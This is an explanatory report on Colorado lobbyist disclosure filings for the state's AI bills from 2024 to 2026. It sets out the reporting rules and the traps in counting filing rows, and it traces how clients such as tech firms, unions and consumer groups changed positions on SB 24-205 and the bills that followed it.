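# Colorado lobbyist disclosure filings on artificial intelligence bills, 2024–2026

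## What must Colorado lobbyists report, and how should a filing be read?

Colorado requires anyone who lobbies state officials for pay to register with the Secretary of State and to disclose, for each bill, which client they represent and that client's position. State law calls the paid person or firm a professional lobbyist, and the client is the company, association, union or other body that hires them. Lobbyists' periodic reports, called disclosure statements, are public and free to search online. Together they give a dated list of the clients with lobbyists working on a bill. From 2024 to 2026, the reports cover a long dispute over SB 24-205, one of the first broad state laws on artificial intelligence in the United States.

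The history covers eight bills. SB means a bill began in the Senate, and HB means it began in the House. The digits after those letters give the year, and "25B" marks the special session of August 2025.

| Bill | What it did or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 24-205 (the 2024 AI Act) | Put duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending | Governor signed it May 17, 2024; a later law replaced it before it took effect |
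| HB25-1212 | Protect whistleblowers at companies that develop large AI models | Failed in 2025 |
| SB25-318 | Narrow the 2024 AI Act and widen its exemptions | Died in committee May 5, 2025 |
| SB25B-004 | Began as a rewrite of the 2024 AI Act and ended as a delay of its start to June 30, 2026 | Passed in August 2025 |
| SB25B-008 | Revise the 2024 AI Act, in competition with SB25B-004 | Failed in August 2025 |
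| HB25B-1008 | Rely mainly on existing consumer-protection and civil-rights law | Failed in August 2025 |
| HB25B-1009 | Postpone the 2024 AI Act and reduce its scope | Failed in August 2025 |
| SB 26-189 (the 2026 replacement) | Replace the 2024 AI Act with a narrower law on automated decision-making technology | Governor signed it May 14, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 |

### Who has to file

Whether someone must register as a lobbyist depends on whether they are paid. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Sunshine Law*, an unofficial copy of the statute with wording from about 2019, defines lobbying as communicating with certain officials, or getting others to do so, to influence a bill, an agency rule or the governor's choice to sign or veto. Those officials include the governor, legislators and the legislature's research staff. Work on a draft bill also counts, even before a legislator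 introduces it.

An employee who spends a third of the week lobbying counts as a professional lobbyist, just as a contract lobbyist does, and names the employer as the client. Registration costs $40 a year under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyist Regulation* (2019) (8 CCR 1505-8). A lobbying firm does not register, but it must file monthly statements, and each lobbyist on its staff must file separately. Only a one-person firm may combine the firm's filings with the lobbyist's. Clients file nothing, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbying Guidance Manual* (2020), so everything in the record about a client comes from the lobbyists it pays.

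Many people can try to influence a legislator on an AI bill without appearing in these filings. Volunteers who receive only their expenses register with the General Assembly, the state legislature, instead. Citizens speaking for themselves are exempt, as are lawyers whose communications count as the practice of law and witnesses who only testify or provide information and say whom they represent. The statute also doesn't require an organization to disclose its members, donors or coalition partners. For example, lobbyists for the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, a client on SB25-318, did not have to list the companies in it.

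State departments report under separate rules. Each principal department names a liaison who reports every month which bills the department lobbied on, how much public money it spent on outside lobbying and how many hours its employees spent lobbying. The governor's cabinet and personal staff are exempt from this reporting. The form does not require a position, and The Gazette's *Colorado governor vetoes union dues bill — again* (2026) noted that executive-branch lobbyists rarely give one. The Department of Law, which the attorney general heads and which would have enforced the 2024 AI Act, is therefore listed on SB25-318 with "n/a" where a company would state its position.

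Legislators tried to close this gap in 2026. *Senate Bill 26-147* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) would have required lobbyists for state departments, the governor's office and the judicial branch to declare one of the same four positions as other lobbyists and update it within 72 hours. It would also have barred legislators and statewide elected officials from serving as a department's designated lobbyist for two years after leaving office. The House passed it 62–2 and the Senate 30–4. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 29, 2026, arguing that it would "erode the separation of powers among the branches of state government" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). SB26-147 therefore did not affect filings on any of the AI bills.

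### What a statement contains, and when it is due

A disclosure statement lists each client that paid $100 or more and the total it paid, which the lobbyist need not divide among bills. It also describes the client's business, reports gifts to officials and spending on media, and notes any bill from which the lobbyist personally stands to gain more than others in the profession. For legislation, it must give the bill number and the client's position. The lobbyist certifies that position only as of the filing date, and the client may change it afterward.

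| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Monthly statement | 15th of the following month |
| Annual statement for the fiscal year, July 1 to June 30 | July 15 |
| New client, legislature in session | 24 hours |
| New client, legislature out of session | 5 business days |
| New bill or new position, legislature in session | 72 hours |

The 72-hour rule is the newest of these requirements and the most important for fast-moving bills. It comes from HB19-1248, the Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Transparency Act*, which Polis signed on May 20, 2019, and it took effect on January 1, 2020. The act also clarified that a lobbyist working through a firm must name the firm's client, and that a lawyer registered as a lobbyist cannot refuse disclosure by citing attorney-client confidentiality.

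SB25-318 illustrates how the 72-hour rule speeds up disclosure. The Senate received the bill on April 28, 2025, and a committee killed it seven days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site that republishes the state's lobbying records. With only the monthly deadline, lobbyists could have waited until after the bill died to report their positions, until May 15 for those taken in April and June 15 for those taken in May. The 72-hour rule required them to report within days, and the state must post electronic filings online within 24 hours of receiving them.

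For this purpose, a "session" also includes the time when a bill the legislature has passed is waiting for the governor. The 2024 session therefore continued in May after legislators had gone home, while the 2024 AI Act awaited Polis's decision. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Temporary & Permanent Adoption* (2021) added rules for people who lobby redistricting commissions and renumbered the rest. "Session" is now Rule 1.12 and "monitoring" is Rule 1.6 in the Secretary of State's *Colorado Regulations § 8 CCR 1505-8-1 Definitions*, with the wording of both unchanged.

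Lobbyists who file late owe modest fines of $20 for each of the first ten business days after a missed deadline and $50 a day after that, a rate that also appears in the newer copy of the statute at Public.Law. By the manual's calculation, the fine for a statement 20 business days late is $700, which the Secretary of State can waive for a personal emergency. The manual ties these automatic fines to monthly and annual statements, so a missed 72-hour entry is probably handled through the complaint process, in which anyone may allege a violation and the office has 21 days for a first review. The office can also suspend a registration for up to a year or revoke it. The 2019-era statute made a willful false statement a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $5,000 and up to twelve months in jail, though the legislature may have changed that penalty since.

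### What the four positions mean

Each filing row in the bill-level record lists a lobbyist or firm, a client, a position, a start date and an end date. The position is the field people quote, but it is less informative than it seems.

"Supporting" means that the client is paying for advocacy in favor of passage. The manual uses the word for both tentative and enthusiastic clients. "Opposing" means that the client wants the whole bill defeated, not just that it dislikes one amendment. Either position applies to the specific bill and not to AI regulation in general, which matters a good deal when the bill rewrites an earlier law. The Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association both filed as opposing SB25-318, but probably for different reasons, since one is a technology trade group and the other represents lawyers who sue employers.

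"Amending" means that the client wants the bill changed and has told an official so. The row does not record what change the client wants, so a company that wants a duty removed and a consumer group that wants it doubled would file identical rows. The lobbyist is supposed to record a position on the whole bill within 72 hours after the amendment passes or fails.

"Monitoring" is the weakest of the four positions. Under the rule, it applies only to a lobbyist who is not currently communicating support or opposition or trying to influence an official on the bill. The manual describes a client who is paying someone to follow the legislation but has not yet told them to argue for or against it. The client's position is better described as undeclared than neutral, because the client may already have a firm view of the bill.

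### One county, eight rows

Bent County is a rural county in southeastern Colorado. In FastDemocracy's list for SB25-318, in a copy stored on February 8, 2026, it has eight filing rows:

| Lobbyist | Type | Position | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB Strategies | Firm | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
| J. Andrew Green & Assoc., Inc. | Firm | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
| Erin Goff | Person | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
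| Carrie Hackenberger | Person | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
| Micki Hackenberger | Person | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
| Lisa LaBriola | Person | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
| Elizabeth Lo | Person | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |
| Kevin Neimond | Person | Monitoring | May 2, 2025 |

The county's eight rows on an AI bill show one client, with no declared position, that had retained two lobbying firms. The two firms and six individuals each had to file, so the same fact appears eight times. A reader who counted rows would mistake this for a team of eight.

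The distortion is large because the same eight names appear together for 13 clients, including IBM, Crowley County, the County Sheriffs of Colorado and the National Association of Theatre Owners. That makes 104 rows, more than a third of the roughly 285 distinct rows for SB25-318. A chart of the bill by row would mostly show which clients hired firms with large staffs.

The rule for these filings is therefore to count distinct clients first, then distinct lobbyists. Each client counts once per bill, however many rows it has, and each lobbyist counts once per bill, however many clients they represent. Firms and individuals are counted separately because a firm and its staff are the same people listed under two headings. Under this rule, Bent County has one client, two firms and six individuals. Adding Crowley County raises the number of clients to two and leaves the other counts unchanged.

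### Other traps in the rows

Applying the rule requires some cleanup of the data, because lobbyists type in client names themselves. Notarize, an online notary company, has eight rows on SB25-318 under three spellings, one of them "Notorize, LLC". The theater owners appear under four versions of their name. Three lobbyists list Amazon as "AMAZON.COM", "Amazon" and "Amazon.com Services LLC", so software that matches text exactly will count three clients. Subsidiaries are harder to handle than spelling. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, but each has its own rows, and counting them as one client or two is a judgment call. The client total for a big bill can vary by a few for these reasons.

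A change of position also adds rows, because the lobbyist closes the old entry with an end date and opens a new one. Children's Hospital Colorado was monitoring SB25-318 on April 29, 2025, and amending it from April 30. Ruth Aponte and her firm both filed each time, so the hospital has four rows. The row with the latest start date gives the final position, unless two lobbyists for one client report different positions at the same time. For example, one lobbyist reported Verizon as opposing the bill while another reported it as amending. Such a client still counts once, with both positions noted.

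Dates need the most caution. Some rows on SB25-318 have start dates before the bill's introduction on April 28, 2025. Consumer Reports lists April 21 and the Colorado Competitive Council lists April 23. These dates may well reflect work on a draft, which the law counts as lobbying. Rows for Amazon, Intuit and United Airlines start on April 1, probably because somebody entered the first day of the reporting month. The Colorado Apartment Association's rows start on May 6, the day after the committee killed the bill, perhaps because the lobbyists put down the date on which they made the entry. Start dates are accurate enough to order events roughly by week, but not to show who acted first.

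End dates are even less reliable. Most rows in the February 2026 copy still list "Current" as the end date, although SB25-318 had died nine months earlier and nobody was still lobbying on it. Filers need not add an end date to their latest position, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyist FAQs* page. The system carries an open entry forward each month until someone closes it.

FastDemocracy's copy of the filings also adds duplicate rows. A block of eight rows at the bottom of its list, starting with Metropolitan State University of Denver and ending with the University of Colorado, repeats several times with every field identical. Genuine rows for the same client differ in at least the lobbyist, the position or a date, so a reader can delete any row that repeats another in all five fields before counting.

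## Who lobbied on the 2024 AI Act, and what positions did they declare?

Eighty-nine clients had lobbyists working on SB 24-205. Only one, Consumer Reports, filed as supporting the bill, while nine filed as opposing it. Most of the others were businesses that wanted changes or were following the bill without declaring a stance. These figures come from FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as archived on December 14, 2025, and reflect each client's latest position.

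| Sector | Supporting | Opposing | Amending | Monitoring | Mixed | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Telecoms, cable and broadcasting | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Health care | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Insurance | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Banking and lending | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| General business | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Labor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
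| Consumer and civil rights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Colleges and law enforcement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **1** | **9** | **40** | **32** | **7** | **89** |

"Mixed" means that a client has no single latest position, usually because two of its lobbyists declared different positions for the same dates. The count reduces about 230 distinct rows to 89 clients. It leaves out the state departments of Law and Public Safety, which listed no position, and Trimpa Group, a lobbying firm that three filers named as their client. Sorting clients into sectors takes some judgment. For example, Uber and Instacart are under technology, and health insurers such as Cigna are under insurance.

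The six business sectors, from technology to general business, account for 75 of the clients. The final declared position was amending for 37 of them, monitoring for 23 and opposing for eight. Hospitals, drug makers and banks nearly all wanted changes. Insurers were more often monitoring, in large part because one firm, Hall & Evans, listed five insurers as monitoring from May 6, 2024, two days before the bill passed. Four of the five have no earlier entry. Each insurer counts as one client, as does the Colorado Hospital Association, whose lobbyists had been seeking changes since April 12.

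Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, has one row, starting May 1. The ACLU of Colorado listed its position as amending from April 24, and AARP, which represents older Americans, listed its position as monitoring from May 2. Few supporters testified at the hearings either. According to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024), a group of students spoke for the bill at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on April 24, and every other witness asked legislators to change or reject it. The committee advanced the bill 3–2.

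### The open opponents

Six of the nine opponents were general business groups: the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Denver Metro, South Metro Denver and Westminster chambers, the Northern Colorado Legislative Alliance and the Adams County Regional Economic Partnership. Two were national trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The ninth was a rail union, the Colorado legislative board of the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen.

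The Denver Metro Chamber's rows start on April 16, and Modugno testified against the bill for the chamber at the Senate hearing on April 24 (Modugno, 2024). The Westminster chamber was monitoring the bill until April 26, then switched to opposing it. The U.S. Chamber's two rows start on May 7, the day before the bill passed.

CCIA's only row starts on May 24, a week after Governor Polis signed the bill, though that may only be the date the row was entered. The row is good evidence that CCIA opposed the bill, but it doesn't show whether CCIA lobbied while legislators were still voting.

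A count of final positions also understates the early opposition. Verizon, the Colorado AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado and Teamsters Local 455 first declared that they opposed the bill and later changed their positions. Another client, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, is in the mixed column because Trimpa Group and its founder, Ted Trimpa, listed their position as opposing, while another lobbyist listed amending.

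### What the amending clients wanted

Some clients listed as "amending" wanted something close to starting over. The Sum & Substance reported that Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, suggested that legislators set up a task force to study a proposed law instead. Her organization is listed as "amending" and the Denver Metro Chamber as "opposing", but the practical difference between the two may have been small.

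Written testimony gives more detail about the changes people wanted. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Salesforce, praised the bill's focus on high-risk uses but asked the Senate committee to limit the definition of a "consequential decision" to whether a person is eligible for something like a loan or a job, leaving out the price and terms. It also wanted to delete the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general and the section on general-purpose AI models.

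In the same packet of testimony, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, argued for a stricter bill. The bill covered an AI system only if it made a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. CDT argued that companies could avoid coverage by having an employee rubber-stamp the system's recommendation, and it wanted the bill to cover any use of AI that could alter the outcome. The Consumer Technology Association objected that "substantial factor" covered too much. CDT also asked for independent audits and an individual right to sue, whereas BSA welcomed the bill's leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. Neither BSA nor CDT is listed as a client in the filing rows, but both groups' requests would have counted as amending.

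The declared positions match the public record well. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists the witnesses before a House committee on May 4 and their positions. Witnesses for eight lobbying clients testified "to amend": TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber, the Colorado Competitive Council, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the Colorado Bankers Association, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Hospital Association. All eight had lobbyists on file as amending that day.

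### How the largest technology companies filed

| Company | Position | Lobbyists and start dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Amending | RXN Group, Mary Hogan and Kathy Orellana (April 19); Joe Dooley (May 6) |
| Microsoft | Amending | Politicalworks and Scott Chase (April 19) |
| Salesforce | Amending | The Capstone Group and Mary Marchun (May 1) |
| Amazon | Amending | Cammie Grant (April 12) |
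| Amazon | Monitoring | Nicholas Probst (March 1); Clear Strategies (April 15) |
| Meta | Amending | Ana Martinez (April 19) |
| Meta | Monitoring | Headwaters Strategies and four individuals (May 6) |

None of the five declared support for or opposition to the bill. Amazon's lobbyists recorded different positions from one another, as did Meta's. Those entries all run to June 30, the end of the state's fiscal year, so nobody reconciled them. Both entries for a company could be accurate, since one lobbyist can press for changes while another only follows the bill.

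Meta's rows could also mean that it stopped seeking changes around May 6 and Martinez never updated the earlier entry. Headwaters' Meta rows begin that day, the same day it moved another client, Tesla, from amending to monitoring. Amazon's dates don't fit that explanation, since its amending and monitoring rows all begin by mid-April. Because Amazon has rows for both positions, the only safe course is to report both.

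Microsoft declared its position as "amending", and it was probably trying to shape the Colorado bill rather than stop it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut legislators on common wording, and that Microsoft and IBM supported the similar bill there. The Colorado disclosure filings list no position for IBM on SB 24-205.

Google declared only that it wanted changes to the bill, but its lobbying firm, RXN Group, publicized opposition to it. Before the Senate hearing, RXN Group announced in a press release that more than 100 AI businesses, developers and entrepreneurs did not support the bill, according to Denver7, a Denver television station. Google is RXN Group's only client in the disclosure filings on this bill, but that doesn't establish that Google paid for the release or approved it.

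### No OpenAI or Anthropic

None of the 89 clients is a company that mainly develops AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no rows under any spelling. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build large models, but they had many other reasons to follow a bill about automated decisions in hiring, housing and lending.

The absence is notable because the first version of the bill would have regulated model developers directly. According to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that version would have required the developer of a general-purpose model to keep a detailed summary of its training content, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and explain the model's design and limits to companies building on it.

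OpenAI was at least indirectly connected to the debate through TechNet, a trade association of technology executives that declared its position as "amending". TechNet gave the Senate committee a memo with examples of its members' work. According to the committee's packet, one example was an OpenAI tool that describes images for blind users. The filings cannot show whether OpenAI asked TechNet for anything.

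The filings omit some opponents of the bill. Smaller developers took part as witnesses and so do not appear. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Colorado startup Thumper AI, called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models. Some national groups are also missing. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, urged senators to oppose the bill in a letter dated April 15 and sent a witness to the hearing, but the filings do not list it as a client.

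### How labor changed its position

Three labor clients opposed the bill within days of its introduction on April 10: the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions; AFT Colorado, which represents teachers and other employees; and Teamsters Local 455. By the time the bill passed, their latest entries in the filings no longer listed them as opposed.

The filings give no reason for the opposition, but the AFL-CIO explained its position at the Senate hearing. Its lobbyist Kjersten Forseth argued that the bill did too little, The Sum & Substance reported. The Denver Metro Chamber also filed in opposition, but for the opposite reason. Forseth objected that the bill relied on companies to report their own problems, and she called self-regulation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it". She also objected that its definitions were too loose to enforce and that it gave developers "rebuttable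 presumptions". Under these, a developer that took the steps listed in the bill would be presumed to have used reasonable care against discrimination unless someone proved otherwise.

Their change of position took place over five days in May:

| Date in 2024 | Action in the legislature | Labor filings |
|---|---|---|
| April 12–13 | None | AFL-CIO, Teamsters and AFT Colorado start as opposing |
| April 24 | Senate committee adopts L.001, a full rewrite | No change by the three |
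| May 2 | Senate adopts L.003, a second full rewrite | No change |
| May 3 | Senate adopts L.005 and passes the bill | Locomotive engineers start as opposing |
| May 4 | House committee adopts L.006 and L.007 | AFL-CIO moves to amending |
| May 6 | None | AFL-CIO moves to monitoring; AFT Colorado moves to amending |
| May 7 | House adopts L.010, L.011 and L.013 | Teamsters' opposing row ends |
| May 8 | House adopts L.014 and passes the bill; Senate agrees | Teamsters move to monitoring |

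All three unions stayed opposed after two amendments that each replaced the bill's whole text but kept the presumption. These were L.001, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), and L.003, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024), which set the law's start date at February 1, 2026.

The AFL-CIO's position changes to amending in its May 4 rows, the same day Forseth testified against the bill in the House committee. *The Worker Freedom Act* (2024), an SEIU Local 105 flyer for another bill, lists her email address at Red Rocks Strategies, the firm that filed for the AFL-CIO, so the difference did not come from two lobbyists being out of touch. The federation may have opposed the bill when she spoke and changed its position after the committee's votes. According to the committee's record, her panel began at 6:33 p.m., and the committee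 adopted L.007 and L.006 about an hour later.

That timing makes it plausible that the House amendments mattered, but doesn't prove it. Several business clients also moved from amending to monitoring in the same few days: State Farm on May 5, Cigna and Tesla on May 6, and the American Council of Life Insurers on May 7. The session ended on May 8, so lobbyists on every side had less left to ask for. That explanation fits the Teamsters' move to monitoring on the last day better than a change in their view of the bill does.

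The AFL-CIO spoke more favorably of the law after it was signed. In a June 4 press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), Forseth praised it as "a framework that promotes equity and transparency". In December the AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado and the Teamsters local signed a letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), that welcomed Colorado's steps toward regulating AI. The change Forseth had asked for had still not been made in July 2025, when a Consumer Reports (2025) paper called on legislators to remove the rebuttable presumption. The paper's co-authors included the Colorado AFL-CIO, according to Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*.

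The Colorado AFL-CIO's rows are also easy to misread. Red Rocks Strategies closed each old entry when the position changed, so its three rows show the federation moving from opposing to amending to monitoring. Dennis Dougherty, who filed separately for the federation, left all three of his entries open until June 30. A search for clients opposing the bill at the end of June 2024 would therefore include the federation, even though its own lobbyist had praised the law almost four weeks earlier.

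## How did the line-up change in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025, unions and the ACLU of Colorado began filing in support of AI bills, while most businesses kept asking for changes. The Colorado Technology Association opposed the 2025 attempt to revise the 2024 AI Act, but by May 2026 it was testifying in favor of the act's replacement.

The table counts clients by their latest position on three of the 2025 bills. It leaves out state bodies that listed no position.

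| Bill | Supporting | Opposing | Amending | Monitoring | Mixed | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB25-1212 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 26 |
| SB25-318 | 1 | 6 | 44 | 39 | 3 | 93 |
| SB25B-004 (early filings only) | 4 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 24 |

### HB25-1212 and the AI safety groups

Lobbyists' clients were more sharply divided over HB25-1212, the bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that develop large AI models, than over the other two bills. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* (2025), in a copy with entries through June 30, 2025, lists seven clients in support, ten opposed and none seeking amendments.

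Four of the supporters were unions: the Colorado AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado, the Colorado Education Association and Teamsters Local 455. The others were the ACLU of Colorado and two AI safety groups, Secure AI Project and Encode. Secure AI Project had five lobbyists on the bill and Encode had three. Neither group is listed in the filings on SB25-318 or the early filings on SB25B-004, two bills that dealt with automated decisions about consumers.

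The opponents were TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association, Comcast, the state cable association, the Colorado Bankers Association, United Airlines and four general business groups, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Lobbyists for the bankers and Comcast were monitoring the bill on February 14, then switched to opposing it on February 24 and 27. The filings don't show why the bankers or United Airlines opposed a bill about AI developers. They may have objected to new whistleblower rules for employers in general.

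Amazon, Apple, Google and TikTok only monitored the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have no entries, even though the bill concerned companies that build large models. A company can leave opposition to a trade association such as TechNet, but the filings cannot show whether any of these companies did.

### SB25-318: 93 clients in a week

SB25-318, the attempt to narrow the 2024 AI Act, lasted only a week but drew 93 clients, compared with 89 for the act itself. FastDemocracy's copy of the filings lists 44 of the 93 as amending, including Google, Amazon, Salesforce, hospitals, banks, chambers of commerce and school groups. Microsoft and Meta, which both lobbied on the 2024 act, are not listed for this bill.

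The 39 monitoring clients make the interest in the bill look broader than it probably was. Nine of them, including IBM and Bent County, had the same two lobbying firms and the same start date, May 2. It looks more like the two firms added the bill to their clients' watch lists than like nine clients separately decided to get involved.

Labor and consumer groups also monitored the bill, including the Colorado AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Consumer Reports, which had been the only client supporting the 2024 AI Act. The bill was an attempt to narrow that law, but the groups' filings don't show that they lobbied against the bill.

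The health insurer Cigna was the only supporter. A data-entry mistake is unlikely, because two sets of lobbyists recorded the same position. One of them, the firm Hall & Evans, listed two other insurance clients as monitoring, so it was not entering one position for every client. The rows don't show which part of the bill Cigna liked.

The lobbying firm Sewald Hanfling Public Affairs represented three of the six opponents: the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Women's Chamber of Commerce and Colorado Concern, a business group. The other three were T-Mobile, the Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police and the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association.

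After the bill died, some legislators tried instead to postpone the 2024 AI Act. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that Representative Brianna Titone stopped them with a late-night filibuster, leaving the dispute for a special session in August.

### The August 2025 special session

The Colorado Sun reported that the original version of Senator Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004, would have moved some duties from users of AI, such as schools and local governments, to the companies that develop it.

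The count of 24 clients comes from an early copy of FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). The bill history in that copy stops at August 21, the day the session opened. Twenty-three of the clients have start dates of August 20 or 21, and the COLOR Action Fund has a start date of August 25.

The Colorado AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado filed in support, as did the Colorado Organization for Latina Opportunity and Reproductive Rights and its affiliate, the COLOR Action Fund. The 14 amending clients included TechNet, Microsoft, eBay, the Colorado Chamber, the Colorado Municipal League and the American Innovators Network. The Colorado Technology Association had opposed SB25-318 but filed as amending on this bill. Amazon only monitored it.

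These positions apply to a version of the bill that was dropped within the week. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, traces the collapse of a tentative deal to "joint and several liability", under which a person harmed by an AI system could recover the full damages from either its developer or the business using it. The deal fell apart after Rodriguez removed protections that would have limited this liability in some circumstances. He withdrew the liability amendment too late to save the deal, then replaced the whole bill with a four-month delay. A client that supported the August 21 version did not necessarily want the delay, although both have the same bill number.

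The count also excludes the three rival bills, on which lobbyists had to file separately. Simon describes SB25B-008 as repealing the law and substituting general anti-discrimination language, and HB25B-1009 as limiting the law to employment and public safety. The third bill, HB25B-1008 from House Democrats, would have let the attorney general sue under existing consumer-protection law while limiting lawsuits by individuals, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). A client that filed as amending on SB25B-004 may have supported one of these bills instead, so its position on SB25B-004 alone does not fully show what it wanted from the session.

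### Who is behind the American Innovators Network?

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for technology startups, launched in April 2025. Neither its name nor the filing by its lobbyist, August Policy Strategies, shows whom it represents.

The American Innovators Network's launch announcement lists five partners: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator, and the technology companies Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph. Axios' *little tech launches new policy coalition* (2025) reported the same backers and said the group would register to lobby. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, joined later. By 2026 the partners also included Slingshot AI and Doppel, according to the American Innovators Network (2026).

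Those companies are probably the network's main funders, but the network calls them "partners," which does not show who pays or how much.

Groups with a wide range of aims can file as "amending." In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network backed a temporary nationwide halt to state AI rules. It filed the same "amending" position on SB25B-004 as the Colorado Behavioral Healthcare Council.

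### The claim that the technology industry hired 150 lobbyists

The best-known lobbying figure from the special session comes from Axios Denver, a local news service. According to Simon, Axios used state records to count about 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill for more than 100 clients. The analysis apparently ran in Axios' *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025) on August 26. The early copy lists only 24 clients, probably because most lobbyists filed later in the session.

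Some later accounts attributed all the lobbyists to one industry. In his column *The big winner of the special session?*, Gazette executive editor Bzdek wrote that the technology industry had hired 150 lobbyists, outnumbering the state's 100 legislators. Simon quoted Axios correctly but later wrote that "the industry" had mobilized more than 150.

Both statements are wrong. Axios counted every client with a lobbyist on the bill, including health care companies that hired several. At most eight of the 24 early clients were technology companies or associations, even counting HopSkipDrive, which arranges rides for children, and Transfr, which makes job-training software. The others included insurers, mortgage lenders, cities, counties and supporters of the bill. If Axios counted everyone who filed, the 150 lobbyists include those from the Colorado AFL-CIO, who lobbied for the bill.

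It is also unclear whether "lobbyists" in this figure means only individuals or includes firms. The early filings list 30 filers, of which 22 are individuals and eight are firms. If Axios counted both, fewer than 150 people were lobbying.

More than 100 clients is a lot for a six-day session, but not for a major Colorado bill. By mid-April of the 2026 regular session, more than 200 companies and organizations had lobbyists working on a worker-safety bill, and nine other bills had each drawn more than 100 organizations and lobbyists, according to Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (2026).

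### Testimony on the 2026 bills

The bill-level copies have a gap in 2026. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the dates and votes for SB26-189 but lists no lobbyists. The same is true of its pages for HB26-1263, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), and HB26-1139, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026). Lobbyists may still have worked on these bills, and the place to check is the Secretary of State's database.

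Committee testimony is the best substitute for lobbyist filings on SB 26-189, although it covers only the people who spoke on one afternoon, many of whom are not lobbyists. It is a fair guide to the positions of the organizations that spoke, since all eight clients checked against the House testimony of May 4, 2024, had filed the same position their witnesses gave.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records the Senate hearing on May 5, 2026, four days after the bill was introduced. Witnesses for nine organizations supported the bill, witnesses for another nine asked to amend it, one was neutral, and nobody testified against it.

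| Organization | HB25-1212 filing | SB25-318 filing | SB25B-004 early filing | SB 26-189 testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU of Colorado | Supporting | None | Supporting | Support |
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Supporting | Monitoring | Supporting | Did not speak |
| Colorado Education Association | Supporting | None | None | Support |
| Consumer Reports | None | Monitoring | None | Amend |
| Colorado Technology Association | Opposing | Opposing | Amending | Support |
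| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Opposing | Amending | Amending | Amend |
| TechNet | Opposing | Amending | Amending | Did not speak |
| American Innovators Network | None | None | Amending | Amend |
| Colorado Hospital Association | None | Amending | None | Support |

The Colorado Technology Association moved furthest. Within a year, it went from opposing a narrower version of the 2024 AI Act to supporting the act's replacement. Among labor groups, the Colorado Education Association supported the replacement bill as written, but Communications Workers of America Local 7799 and the Boulder Area Labor Council wanted changes.

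The "to amend" group was again mixed, with the Colorado Chamber and the Consumer Data Industry Association alongside Consumer Reports and Towards Justice, a workers' rights group. Axios Denver (2026) reported that the Colorado Chamber had expressed support at the hearing, while the official record lists it as wanting amendments. Both can be true, since a witness can support a bill and still want a few changes.

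Less is recorded about the other two bills, which both became law. HB26-1139 sets rules for using AI in health insurers' coverage decisions and bars them from covering psychotherapy conducted by AI, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026). Two witnesses, representing COMBINE and the Mental Health Advocacy Network of Colorado, spoke at its Senate committee hearing, and both supported the bill, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1139* (2026).

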